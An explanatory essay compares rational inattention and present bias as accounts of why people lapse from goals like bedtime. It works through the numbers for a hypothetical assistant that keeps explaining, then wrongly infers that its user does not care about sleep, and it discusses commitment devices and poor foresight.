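# Information-flooding assistants: how AI fails when it treats a user's bias as a lack of information

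## Two explanations of why people act against their own goals

An information-flooding assistant is an AI assistant that treats a user's lapses as failures to take in information and responds with more of it. A lapse here is a choice that goes against a goal the user stated beforehand. The assistant is a constructed model, and nobody has documented a deployed system that behaves entirely like it, though several show parts of its behaviour. Whether more information helps depends on why people lapse, which economists and psychologists were debating long before chatbots existed.

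Someone may say at noon that they want to be asleep by eleven and still be watching videos at midnight. Kroese and colleagues (2014) named this behaviour in *Bedtime procrastination* and limited the term to cases where nothing external prevents an on-time bedtime. In a diary study reported in *Why we postpone sleep* (Suh, 2026), college students went to bed later than they had intended on 54% of nights, and 99% of them did so at least once in two weeks. They mostly still got up at their usual time, so they lost up to an hour of sleep on late nights.

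One explanation is that the viewer did not take in the consequences of staying up late, because they never looked at the clock or had only a vague idea of how the next morning would feel. The other is that they knew the consequences but wanted the video more at that moment. The students' own reasons give some support to both explanations. 32.6% said they lost track of time, which sounds like a failure of attention, while 20% said they wanted some time for themselves, which does not. Nauts and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 habitual procrastinators for *The Explanations People Give for Going to Bed Late* and found a similar split between mindless and deliberate delay. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence about causes, but each explanation also has a formal theory behind it, and the theories are easier to compare.

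### When attention has a price

The first explanation draws on the theory of rational inattention, founded by the economist Christopher Sims. In this theory, people choose how much to learn before they act, weighing better choices against the attention they require. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) treated a person as something like a telephone line with limited capacity. The person's actions can depend on the world only through the information the line carries. They therefore have to decide what is worth knowing, and it is sensible to ignore the rest.

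Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what this implies for a choice between separate options, such as "go to bed" and "watch another video". Their decision maker starts with some beliefs about what each option is worth, may investigate in any way they like, and then picks whatever looks best. Investigating costs something, in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes. A rough way to picture the cost is a fee for every yes-or-no question the person asks. If the person investigates as well as possible given the fee, their choices follow this rule:

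P(i) = w(i) × exp(u(i)/λ) ÷ [the sum, over all options j, of w(j) × exp(u(j)/λ)]

P(i) is the probability of choosing option i, given what the options are really worth. The utility u(i) is option i's true payoff to the person, whether or not they have noticed it. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in payoff into ratios of probability. The information cost λ measures how much effort attention takes, and the higher it is, the less choices respond to what is at stake. The prior weight w(i) is the average chance that the person picks option i before they have looked into the case at hand, though it is easy to misread as a belief. If "one more video" has usually seemed harmless, it has a large weight at the start of the evening. The division at the end only makes the probabilities add up to one.

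Matějka and McKay illustrate the model with a traveller who can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. In one version of the example, one bus is fast (worth 1) and the other slow (worth 0), but the traveller doesn't know which is which. The train is certain to be worth ½. The traveller never takes the train, because a little investigation always makes one of the buses a better choice, and the two buses have equal prior weights. The rule then gives the traveller a 98% chance of boarding the fast bus when λ is ¼, 73% when λ is 1, and 56% when λ is 4. The traveller never errs when λ is 0 and relies on prior knowledge alone when λ is infinite.

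Multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, because people look harder when more is at stake. The rule also has only one set of utilities, so a person wants the same things when speaking at noon as when holding the phone at midnight. A lapse can therefore only be an error, and it must disappear when information is free. On this theory, someone who knows everything relevant and still watches the video must prefer the video.

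Researchers are actively using this framework. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, keep the same rule, with full information as the special case of zero cost, and ask how much a researcher can infer about people's payoffs and attention costs from their choices. The researcher can infer much less without knowing what people believed beforehand. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, looked for utilities and attention costs that would explain how groups of YouTube viewers commented on and rated videos, and found them for most groups. This shows that the theory can fit the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out other theories.

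### When the present weighs more

The second explanation is that a person's preferences shift as the moment of choice gets near. Economists usually model this as present bias, which means giving extra weight to rewards available now. Present bias is a motivational bias, one that leads people to act against their own goals because of desire, temptation or self-image. Such biases can persist even when people have full information.

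O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) set out the standard model in *Present Bias*. Utility now counts in full, and utility x periods from now is multiplied by β × δ^x. Here δ is ordinary patience (close to 1 over a day or a week), and β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of all future utility. If β is exactly 1, the person is a textbook discounter, whose ranking of options doesn't change with the date.

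*Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a lecture by the economist David Laibson (2010), uses a thought experiment to show what β does. A person chooses between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then makes the same choice for a week from now. Suppose that each minute is worth one unit, δ is 1 and β is 0.7. Today the short massage is worth 15 and the long one 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the person takes the short one. For the massages a week from now, β applies to both, so they are worth 10.5 and 14, and the person chooses the long one although they have learned nothing new about massages.

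The same model applies to the viewer, where v is the pleasure of the next video and c is the harm of a tired morning. At noon both are in the future, so the person discounts both by β and plans to stop if c is larger than v. At midnight the video is immediate but the morning is still in the future, so the person compares v with βc. Whenever v is between βc and c, the person sincerely plans to sleep and then watches the video.

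Constant impatience cannot explain this. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that if someone cares just 1% more about today than tomorrow, and discounts at that steady rate, a year from now counts for about one fortieth as much as today. Nobody cares that little about next year. Someone who noticeably prefers today to tomorrow but has a normal concern for next year must give the present special weight.

### Seeing the lapse coming

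O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe two extremes in how well people predict their own future preferences. Sophisticated people know exactly how their preferences will change. Naive people believe that tomorrow they will want what they want today, and they keep believing it. A naive viewer says "just one more" and means it every time. Most people seem to be somewhere in between, aware that their preferences will change but underestimating how much.

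One surprising result of the 1999 analysis is that self-knowledge does not always help. It helps with unpleasant tasks, because a sophisticated person sees that they would keep putting the task off and so does it now. But it can backfire with pleasures. Suppose someone is saving a good bottle for an anniversary but feels certain they will open it a week early. They then have less reason to hold out the week before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to tonight. A naive person waits longer because they expect to save the bottle for the anniversary and so have more reason to hold out.

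Sophistication does give people whose preferences will shift a reason to restrict what they can choose later, a motive Laibson derived from the discounting model in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that restricts one's own later choices or makes some of them less attractive, such as keeping no alcohol in the house. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, place these devices on a scale from hard, with real penalties, to soft, with little consequence beyond a guilty conscience. They add that an arrangement's terms alone don't determine whether it counts as a commitment device. Loan repayments force the borrower to save, for example, but most people borrow because they want the cash. People who only partly understand their problem may also choose commitments too weak to work. John, in *When Commitment Fails*,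 found a pattern that fits this explanation among savers in the Philippines, whose penalties may have been too low to keep them from defaulting.

The way options are presented to people, often by someone else, is called choice architecture. It includes defaults, order, delays and ease of exit. For example, one video app starts the next episode unless the viewer stops it, and another waits for a tap. The default differs, but the videos and what the viewer knows about the next day are the same.

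Whether either arrangement is a help or a nuisance depends on what the person wants, and they want different things at noon and at midnight. Reflective endorsement means approving of something when informed, calm and not facing the temptation. Someone who is glad on Sunday afternoon that the household charges its phones in the kitchen endorses that rule, even if they complain about it at midnight. The closest concept in the economics literature is the "long-run perspective" in O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper, which is "what you would wish now (if you were fully informed)" about your future behaviour. This amounts to setting β to 1 in the formula.

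Being informed matters as much as being calm. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner, Rachel, who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. The contract is good for her if she judges the run correctly when she signs it. But by mile seven she knows more about how her legs feel, and at the front door she may have forgotten how much the last run hurt. Revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose, can't settle what she wants, because her two choices conflict. Calm people can be wrong, so someone who overrides the midnight self on the noon self's behalf takes the risk that the noon self is mistaken.

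### The same lapse, different help

At midnight, the two viewers look the same to an observer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers simulated agents' preferences, false beliefs and temptations together from how they move around a simple grid. Its inferences resembled those of human judges, but a few actions often fit several explanations. A longer record of the same kind may not help either. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) considered people who decide each day whether to finish a task. They proved that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline nears, any degree of present bias, including none, fits the data under some pattern of payoffs.

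So an observer needs to look at a different kind of choice, and *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends a standard test that moves both options into the future. On Monday, the observer asks the viewer to choose between the video and sleep for Thursday at midnight. A viewer who doesn't understand the harm of late nights should choose the video for Thursday too, while a tempted viewer will choose sleep for Thursday but the video tonight. The noon resolution is an informal version of this test and points towards temptation, but it isn't conclusive. Attention may take more effort at midnight, when the viewer is tired. And as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, an immediate reward is also more certain than a promised one, so delaying both options removes that difference along with the temptation.

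The two explanations predict that different kinds of help will work. If the problem is attention, it should help to make the lost sleep easier to notice, for example with a clock in the corner of the screen or a line giving the hours left until the alarm. Removing options should be worth nothing to such a person, who would never pay to have fewer. If the problem is present bias, the viewer discounts tomorrow's tiredness by a factor of β, and repeating a fact they already knew changes nothing. New information can still change the decision of someone who had badly underestimated how tired they would be. Otherwise, the help has to change what is available at midnight or let the person decide at noon.

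In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?*, Avery, Giuntella and Jiao (2022) gave activity trackers to 508 students at Oxford and Pittsburgh and paid some of them for meeting bedtime and sleep targets that the students set themselves. At the start, only 43% slept seven to nine hours, though more than 90% said their ideal was above seven. The payments made students 13% more likely to sleep the recommended amount, and the time came from screen use, which fell by about 40 minutes. This result is consistent with temptation, which the money could have outweighed, but rational inattention also predicts an improvement because people give a decision more attention when the stakes are higher.

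The targets are stronger evidence, because a person who lacks only information has no reason to set a restrictive target and risk losing rewards. Sixty per cent of the students made some form of commitment this way, and the more present-biased students were more likely to do it. Optimism probably explains some of those targets, though. Many students were overconfident about meeting them and remembered sleeping longer than their trackers recorded, and these overconfident students chose targets that were too ambitious. They did, then, lack correct information about their own sleep, which they experience every night. Avery and colleagues suggest that an error that persists despite so much feedback may be motivated by what the students would like to believe about themselves.

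## A bedtime assistant, worked through with numbers

A user tells their assistant at noon that they want to be in bed by eleven, but on most nights they are still watching videos at midnight. The user is present-biased, but the assistant has no concept of present bias, so it attributes every lapse to inattention. It makes no arithmetic errors, and its only aim is to get the user the sleep they asked for. The example is constructed and uses round numbers to make the calculations easy to check.

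### The user at noon and at eleven

The user values a good night's sleep at 10 and a late evening of videos at 6. They enjoy the videos immediately but feel the benefit of sleep the next day. Their β is 0.5, so anything in the future counts for half. At noon both options are in the future, and the user prefers sleep by 5 to 3. At eleven at night the videos count in full while sleep still counts for half, so the user prefers videos by 6 to 5. The preference flips only if the bias is fairly strong, with β below 0.6. With the β of 0.7 from Laibson's massage example, the user would still prefer sleep at that hour, by 7 to 6.

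A user who always acted on this comparison would watch every night. Real people are less regular, so suppose that passing moods add random variation to the comparison. Economists often model this variation as logit noise, in which the odds of choosing an option are e raised to the power of its advantage divided by the scale of the noise. Here the advantage of watching and the scale are both 1, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the user lapses on 73% of nights.

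The user already knows what a late night does to them, and the value of 10 reflects that. Hearing it again doesn't change the 10, the 6 or β, so they lapse on 73% of nights whatever the assistant tells them.

### How the assistant explains the lapses

The assistant has learned from the noon conversation that sleep is worth 10 to the user and watching 6. It therefore sets v at 4, where v now stands for how much more sleep is worth than watching. It also takes account of habit, with a prior weight of 0.8 on watching and 0.2 on sleep. For two options, the rule from Matějka and McKay becomes

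P(lapse) = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × exp(v/λ))

The assistant has fixed v and the weights, so it can explain the lapses only by adjusting the information cost λ. At λ = 10, exp(4/10) is about 1.49, and the rule gives 0.8 ÷ 1.098, or 73%. This close match is no evidence for the theory, because the assistant had one observation to explain and one free number to adjust. It could have matched any lapse rate between zero and 80% by choosing a different λ.

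Assuming that people choose sensibly is quite normal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both assume that people maximise expected reward. This can work very well, as when Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. But Rawat and Rust also describe a problem in both fields: several different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

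Some researchers have built simulated assistants that trace a user's mistakes to what the user knows. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, argue that a lot of seemingly irrational behaviour, such as looking for a phone in odd places, is sensible given a faulty memory. Their simulated user sees an object in one room of a maze and must remember it to choose the right exit, while the memory decays at a rate the assistant doesn't know. The method estimates that rate from fewer than 100 observed moves. An assistant using it can then give a small hint to a user who remembers fairly well and direct advice to one who forgets quickly. Forgetting is this user's problem because the researchers designed the user that way. If the problem were temptation instead, the same assistant could still offer only hints and advice.

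### Why it keeps explaining

The bedtime assistant next works out what would happen if attention took the user less effort. If a good explanation cut λ from 10 to 2, the rule predicts that lapses would fall from 73% of nights to 35%, and at λ = 1 to only 7%. The assistant values each avoided lapse at 4, so it has good reason to try for the drop to 35%, which would be worth about 1.5 a night.

The assistant begins with a reminder: "It's 10:55. Your bedtime is 11:00." The user keeps watching. In the assistant's model, a user who had taken in the reminder would probably have gone to bed. It therefore infers that the message may not have got through, and sends it again at 11:10 and 11:25. Suppose the assistant assumes each reminder has a 50% chance of getting through and cutting λ to 2. Its forecast of lapses is then 54% after one reminder, 45% after two and 40% after three. Another reminder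 always lowers the forecast a little, and the formula includes no penalty for sending one.

Its explanations also get longer. Because λ penalizes each question the user has to settle, the assistant tries to settle some of them for the user. It might say, "If you start another episode now, you'll be asleep at about 12:40. Your alarm is set for 6:45, which leaves you six hours, and after a night like that last Tuesday you told me you couldn't concentrate until lunch." The user no longer has to look up the alarm, do the subtraction or recall last Tuesday. But they have to read three times as much, when they are already tired, and the assistant doesn't count that extra reading, only the questions it has answered.

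According to this theory, raising the stakes works just as well as reducing the effort that attention takes. The assistant therefore adds up the lost sleep: "You've stayed up past eleven on 22 of the last 30 nights. On those nights you slept 64 minutes less on average, which comes to more than 23 hours this month."

All of these messages are true and relevant. The user reads them, agrees with them, and lapses on 73% of nights.

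### How "you didn't understand" becomes "you don't care"

The assistant can't keep believing both that the user values sleep at 4 more than watching and that its explanations have cut λ to 2. Ten lapses in two weeks are about 45 times as likely at a lapse rate of 73% as at 35%, so the assistant soon notices that something is wrong. It can conclude either that the explanations failed and λ is still 10, in which case it should explain better, or that the user understood and v is lower than it thought. It can't consider the true explanation, which is that the user understood, cares and is tempted.

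The lapse rate can't settle which of the two it is. Setting the rule equal to 73% and solving for v gives

v = 0.386 × λ

so the data fix the ratio and nothing else. (The 0.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the habit odds in favour of watching, minus the 1 by which watching wins at eleven.) To get a value for v, the assistant has to decide what λ is, and that depends on how well it thinks its explanations have worked.

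| λ the assistant assumes | Lapses it predicts if v = 4 | Actual lapses | v it infers from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 73% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 35% | 73% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 7% | 73% | 0.39 |

Now suppose the user answers one of the long explanations with "Yes, I know, I'll be wrecked tomorrow." The reply is honest and accurate, and the assistant treats it as good evidence that λ has fallen. Since the user lapses as often as before, it infers that v must have fallen too. Each explanation that it believes the user has understood therefore lowers its estimate of how much they care about sleep. The effect is harshest on users who read the messages carefully and say so, because they will soon look indifferent to sleep. Users who swipe the messages away unread will keep getting them.

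The assistant can stop protecting the bedtime even though its estimate never quite reaches zero. Suppose it also counts the annoyance of an interrupted evening as a loss of 0.5 a night. By its estimate, even a message certain to send the user to bed would gain them only v, which is less than 0.5 once λ is below about 1.3. At that point at the latest, the assistant gives up and tells the user, "You don't seem to mind late nights, so I've turned off your reminders." This is considerate by its own estimate, but the user's actual loss from each lapse, counted without present bias, is still 4, as it was on the first evening.

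The assistant would have reached this conclusion much sooner if the videos had been slightly better. If watching were worth 6.5 instead of 6, the user would lapse on 82% of nights, which is more than the habit weight of 80%. No positive v can produce a rate that high at any λ, so the assistant would have to infer that the user prefers watching.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* warns about this mistake. If someone repeatedly fails to choose what they prefer because of a systematic bias, a program that treats the failures as random errors may conclude that they don't prefer it after all. The paper's example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Its own program allows for temptation. In one test, a simulated agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. The program put the probability that the agent preferred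 the café at 0.59, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is hardly decisive, and three meals are little evidence, but the program could allow for the agent having acted against its own preference, which the bedtime assistant can't represent. In a separate test, 120 people judged why an agent had ended up at the doughnut shop, knowing that it had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

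### What changes if habits can adjust

For simplicity, the calculations so far keep the habit weights at 0.8 and 0.2 even when λ changes. In the full theory, as Kristensen and Zhu set it out, the weights are the average chances of choosing each option, so they shift whenever the person's beliefs or λ change.

Matějka and McKay show that people in their model never choose an option that is worse in every possible situation. A user who was sure that sleep was worth 4 more every night would have nothing to find out and would never lapse, even with λ at 10. The user can lapse only if they believe the videos are the better choice on some nights. Suppose that before looking into a particular evening, they think there is a 44% chance that sleep is worth 4 more and a 56% chance that watching is. With λ at 10, the full theory then produces weights very close to 0.8 and 0.2, and a lapse rate of 73%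 on nights when sleep is better. Kristensen and Zhu's version of the theory allows these beliefs to be wrong.

With the same beliefs, cutting λ to 2 raises the average chance of choosing sleep from 0.2 to 0.42, because a user who can check more easily will more often discover a night worth sleeping through. Lapses on those nights fall to 16% rather than 35%, and at λ = 1 they fall to 2%. The simplification therefore makes the assistant underestimate what its explanations should achieve, and under the full theory it would have even more reason to escalate.

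The assistant can also still drift towards concluding "you don't care". Choices still depend only on how large the payoffs are relative to λ, so an assistant that becomes convinced that λ is 2 rather than 10 can explain the same 73% by supposing that every payoff is a fifth of what it thought, which puts v at 0.8.

### A lock set at noon

Instead of sending another message, the assistant could offer at noon to lock the video app from eleven until morning. The present-biased user knows that without the lock they will watch on 73% of nights. At noon, they count each of those nights as a loss of 2, which is half the difference between 10 and 6. The lock is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 × 0.73, or about 1.46 a night. This calculation assumes that the random variation at eleven is only error. If some of it reflected evenings when the videos really were unusually good, the lock would block those too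 and be worth somewhat less.

A merely inattentive user, by contrast, would gain nothing from the lock. Economists derive this from preferences over menus, which are sets of options to choose from later. At noon, the user chooses between a menu with only sleep and a menu with both sleep and videos. *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs* (de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues, 2017) sets out which preferences over menus fit someone who will later choose how much information to acquire. One requirement is that adding an option never makes a menu worse, since the person can ignore it. Another is that adding an option makes no difference if something already on the menu is at least as good in every situation. The user should therefore be indifferent to the lock if sleep is always better than watching, and should want to avoid the lock if watching is sometimes better. *Posterior-Separable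 Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) keeps the principle that "flexibility is never harmful" in a more specialised version of the theory.

With the mixed beliefs described above and λ at 10, a lock would leave the inattentive user worse off by about 0.5 a night. At λ = 2 the loss would be about 1.1, because someone who can easily find out which kind of night it is benefits more from having the choice. de Oliveira and colleagues prove that, in general, the more easily a person can get information, the stronger their desire for flexibility. So the better the assistant thinks its explanations work, the less reason it sees to offer a lock.

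All this holds only for the full theory. If the weights are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 and sleep is always worth 4 more than watching, the value formula in Kristensen and Zhu makes an unlocked evening worth about 0.9 more than watching and a locked one worth 4 more, so a lock would be worth about 3.1. But weights that stay fixed even when the user knows better describe a habit that information can't change, and removing options can help with that. The bedtime assistant uses fixed weights as a shortcut for forecasting lapses and uses the full theory to value locks.

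### What the choice of menu reveals

The lock is useful to an observer even if the user turns out not to need it, because the two explanations lead to different predictions about whether anyone would want it. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) defines a preference for commitment as a preference for a smaller menu. In the paper's example, a person would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger when asked in the morning, but knows that they will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. They may pick a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu.

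In their model, each option has a value when the person can commit to it in advance, and a pull when it is available. The person chooses the option with the highest total of value and pull, then loses the difference between the strongest pull available and the pull of what they chose. The bedtime numbers fit this model if the videos have a pull of 3 and sleep has none. Seen from noon, sleep has a value of 5 and watching 3, so the totals at eleven are 5 for sleep and 6 for watching, as before. The user watches and gets only 3, so a lock that guarantees 5 is worth 2 on such a night.

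Now suppose the pull of the videos is only 1. The totals are 5 and 4, so the user goes to bed, but resisting the videos leaves them worse off by 1. They would still give up as much as 1 to have the lock, even though they never lapse. An assistant that looked only at bedtimes would miss this loss, and the figure of 1.46 leaves out losses of this kind.

Gul and Pesendorfer also disagree with the present-bias model about how the lock affects the user's welfare. In the present-bias model, the person has different preferences at eleven than at noon, and the lock lowers the eleven o'clock self's payoff from 6 to 5. Removing an option is therefore never an unambiguous gain, because one of the two selves loses. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences don't change between noon and night. Temptation lowers the person's welfare, so removing it makes them better off. The two models predict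 the same behaviour when a person always gives in, so watching what people do won't settle this disagreement.

The test works less well in the other direction, because people who would benefit from a lock don't always want one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a simulated agent with the foresight to know it will be tempted, which takes a longer and more dangerous path to avoid passing a small reward on the way to a big one. The naive version of the bedtime user expects to compare 5 with 3 at eleven, as they do at noon. They therefore expect to lapse on only 12% of nights and value the lock at about 0.24, a sixth of what it is worth to them. If the lock is any trouble to set up, they will decline it. So wanting a lock is much better evidence that a user is tempted than not wanting one is evidence that they aren't. Most of the students who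 set their own sleep targets for Avery and colleagues did want such restrictions.

### People who would rather not decide

Even a clear preference for fewer options may not come from temptation. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) describes a person choosing between three mobile phone providers. One offers three plans, another offers six, and the third offers forty, including all the plans the other two offer. The person prefers six plans to either three or forty, because three is too few and they dread working out which of the forty is best. Ortoleva calls this dread thinking aversion.

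The standard theory of rational inattention doesn't predict this, even though it is about the effort of thinking, because it assumes people can ignore the extra thirty-four plans without any effort. Ortoleva's phone customer can't do that, or at least doesn't expect to be able to.

There is some evidence that such people are common. Ortoleva reports an experiment by Salgado in which people had to choose one of 50 lotteries. Before choosing, they could ask a computer to replace the 50 with five random ones they hadn't seen. This risked a much worse selection, yet 48% did it, compared with 32% when there were only 25 lotteries to begin with. Fear of regret could also explain a wish for fewer options, since a bigger menu offers more chances to choose wrongly. But people behaved much the same whether or not they knew they would later find out which lottery had been best.

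A user might therefore accept the bedtime lock to avoid making a decision every night. To distinguish this from temptation, the assistant could reduce the number of videos instead of locking them all away. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, only the most tempting option on the menu matters, so cutting forty videos to five doesn't help a tempted user if their favourite series is among the five. The same cut should considerably relieve someone who hates deciding, just as more people asked for help with 50 lotteries than with 25.

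### A user who didn't know

People say they value their privacy but give away personal data for very little, and many researchers attribute this to present bias. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* reports a field experiment that investigated the cause by putting prices on precommitment and flexibility. Participants favoured flexibility. The paper concludes that people were mainly uncertain about what would happen to their data, and it recommends clearer information and a right to change one's mind later. People who are naive about their own temptation would also see little use in precommitment, so the result doesn't rule out temptation completely, but it is what one would expect from people who lack information.

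The bedtime assistant could also have a user like this. Suppose this user has no present bias. Sleep is worth 10 to them and watching 6, but they recently started a demanding job and blame it for their tiredness. They think it more likely than not that another hour of videos does them good. With the mixed beliefs from before and λ at 10, they lapse on 73% of nights, and for the first few weeks their record looks exactly like the tempted user's.

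The assistant sends this user a long explanation comparing their mornings after early and late nights in the same working weeks, which tells them something they didn't know. If the explanation cuts λ to 2, lapses fall to 35% under the assistant's simple formula, and to 16% if the user's habits adjust as well. With λ = 2 and a 35% lapse rate, the formula gives v = 4, so the assistant still correctly infers that the user cares about sleep. If the assistant had offered this user a lock at noon, they would have rightly turned it down, because they can now tell which nights are worth staying up for.

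## The theory that would justify more explanation: impatience as poor foresight

The user who blamed a new job for their tiredness needed only one good explanation, so the assistant's approach works well for them. If most people who act against their own goals are like this user, the approach is roughly right. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, make the strongest case that many of them are. In their theory, a person can care about next year exactly as much as about today and still act impatiently, because next year is harder to foresee. Laibson doesn't deny that temptation is real, since he had earlier used present bias to explain why people restrict their own choices.

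The economist Arthur Pigou expressed this idea in 1920, when he wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective". He thought that future pleasures look small for the same reason that past ones do. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who notices a pothole some way ahead. The driver would lose 2 by swerving now and 4 by hitting the hole. But the usual loss from a pothole is only about 1, and the driver can't judge this one well from a distance, so on average they estimate a loss of 1.3. They drive on and lose 4, even though they care about the car.

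### Why distant rewards look smaller

Suppose a reward t periods away is really worth u. The person imagines it and forms an estimate s, which is right on average but contains random error. Gabaix and Laibson assume that the variance of this error, a measure of its spread, grows with distance and equals σ_ε² × t. The person therefore sees an immediate reward without error, while the error for a reward ten periods away has ten times the variance of the error for a reward one period away. The person also has a rough idea of what this kind of reward is usually worth. Such rewards have an average value of µ and a variance of σ_u².

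A sensible person relies on the new estimate only as far as it is reliable, and otherwise sticks to the average:

best guess = µ + D(t) × (s − µ), where D(t) = σ_u² ÷ (σ_u² + σ_ε² × t)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ_u², and writing α for σ_ε² ÷ σ_u², gives

D(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + αt)

So α measures the noise in looking one period ahead relative to how much these rewards actually differ from one another. If the average µ is close to zero, the person values the reward at D(t) × u on average, which is how an economist would write discounting. Gabaix and Laibson think zero is often a fair assumption, since good and bad events roughly cancel out and even pleasant things take time away from something else.

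The table shows how much a reward worth 10 appears to be worth at different delays when α is 0.1. The last column gives the values for someone who really does discount, at a steady rate that matches the first row.

| Periods until the reward | D(t) | Average estimate of a reward worth 10 | Value to a steady discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

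The poor forecaster's apparent discount rate falls from 10% a period at the start to 5% after ten periods and 2.5% after thirty. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic, and it is a large part of why they proposed present bias. The exact formula requires the variance to grow linearly, but the discount rate also falls if the variance grows more and more slowly. The rate would be constant only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

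Estimates of distant events move towards the average rather than towards zero. If the average is 1, something that will be worth −1 seems neutral from ten periods away and mildly pleasant from further off. So a terrible morning next month can seem much like an average one.

### The bedtime user, without the bias

This model also produces the bedtime choices that a β of 0.5 produced, even though the user here has no present bias. Suppose each period is an hour, α is still 0.1, and the benefit of a good night's sleep arrives at nine the next morning. At eleven at night, the user sees accurately that the videos are worth 6, but sleep, really worth 10, seems worth 5 on average, so they usually watch. At noon, the user sees neither value clearly. The videos seem worth about 2.9 and sleep about 3.2, so the user plans an early night.

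A clearer view of the morning can help this user. Gabaix and Laibson point out that someone who imagines the future several times and averages the results will make smaller errors. Averaging two independent attempts halves the variance, which lowers α to 0.05. Sleep then seems worth 6.7, enough for the user to go to bed on an average night. In another version of the theory, people assemble a picture of the future from building blocks, and each extra block takes effort but makes the picture more accurate. An assistant that mentions the alarm, the hours left and how last Tuesday went supplies some of those blocks. The present-biased user would still value sleep at 5, however clearly they saw the morning.

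Even here, the assistant has little reason to repeat itself. A second copy of the same reminder contains the same errors and omissions as the first, so it adds no independent information about the morning.

Like the inattentive user, this one would turn down a lock at noon, because they expect to see the morning more clearly at eleven. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this may explain why so few people buy commitment devices. They mention personal trainers and website blockers as uncommon exceptions, and most experiments find that people will pay little or nothing to limit themselves. But Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that naive present-biased people won't pay either. They also prove that a "confused social scientist" who fitted an ordinary discounting model to the choices of people with poor foresight would recover D(t) and mistake it for their real preferences.

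### Practice, thinking time and imagination

If impatience comes from poor forecasting, people should become more patient when they can forecast better. Gabaix and Laibson collect much evidence consistent with this. People with higher IQ scores tend to discount future rewards less, and people who are drunk or have to keep something else in mind discount them more. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys faced with an abstract choice on a screen behaved as if a reward lost 10% of its value every second. When the researchers presented the same timing as a foraging problem, which monkeys understand, most of this impatience disappeared. Much of the human evidence is less informative, because alcohol and distraction could weaken self-control as well as foresight.

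Imas, Kuhn and Mironova ran a more direct test, which Gabaix and Laibson describe. Participants divided work between the present and a later date. One group decided immediately, and another had an hour to think first. The hour moved measured discounting by 16 percentage points towards patience but had little effect on other decisions. Among those who had to wait, people who were better at processing information chose relatively more patiently. These results look more like the effect of thinking than of an impulse wearing off. But other theories also support waiting periods, and *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* lists cooling-off periods among the remedies for temptation. The experiment also gave people an hour to think, which is quite different from sending them messages for an hour.

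Training people to picture the future seems to help too. Gabaix and Laibson credit interventions by John and Orkin and by Ashraf and colleagues, both from 2022, with economically large benefits. In an earlier experiment by Peters and Büchel, imagining a future period made people place more value on rewards arriving then. It is hard to tell from this whether people's picture of the future became more accurate or just more appealing. Someone who imagines a leisurely breakfast after eight hours' sleep may want it more without learning anything about sleep.

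Bedtime is an awkward case for the theory because the theory emphasizes practice. Someone who stays up late on 22 nights out of 30 has often experienced the mornings that follow, and the delay is only ten hours, so they should be good at forecasting those mornings by now. If they still forecast badly, as the overconfident Oxford and Pittsburgh students did, the theory doesn't explain why.

### A brochure about Social Security

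Retirement is a much better fit, because most people have no practice at it and the consequences can last for decades. Here Gabaix and Laibson cite *Would People Behave Differently If They Better Understood Social Security?*, a study by the economists Liebman and Luttmer (2015), who randomly divided 2,483 working Americans, mostly in their early sixties, into two groups. In early 2009 one group received a brochure about Social Security, the public pension system, and then an invitation to a 15-minute online tutorial. The other group received nothing.

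The materials explained how benefits rise when people work longer or claim later, and how the earnings test reduces current benefits for some people who are still working but makes up for it with higher benefits later. Readers learned that an average couple aged 65 has a 47% chance that at least one will reach 90. They also read stories about real retirees, including Leon, a 91-year-old former chemistry teacher who had worked until he was 70 and said he had no money worries.

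Thirteen months later, 74% of the control group were still in the labour force, and the figure for the informed group was 4 percentage points higher. That is a large effect for one brochure and 15 minutes online. Only 64% of the original sample completed the follow-up survey, and the rate was somewhat higher in the informed group. But even if all the extra respondents in that group had been working, they would account for less than half the effect.

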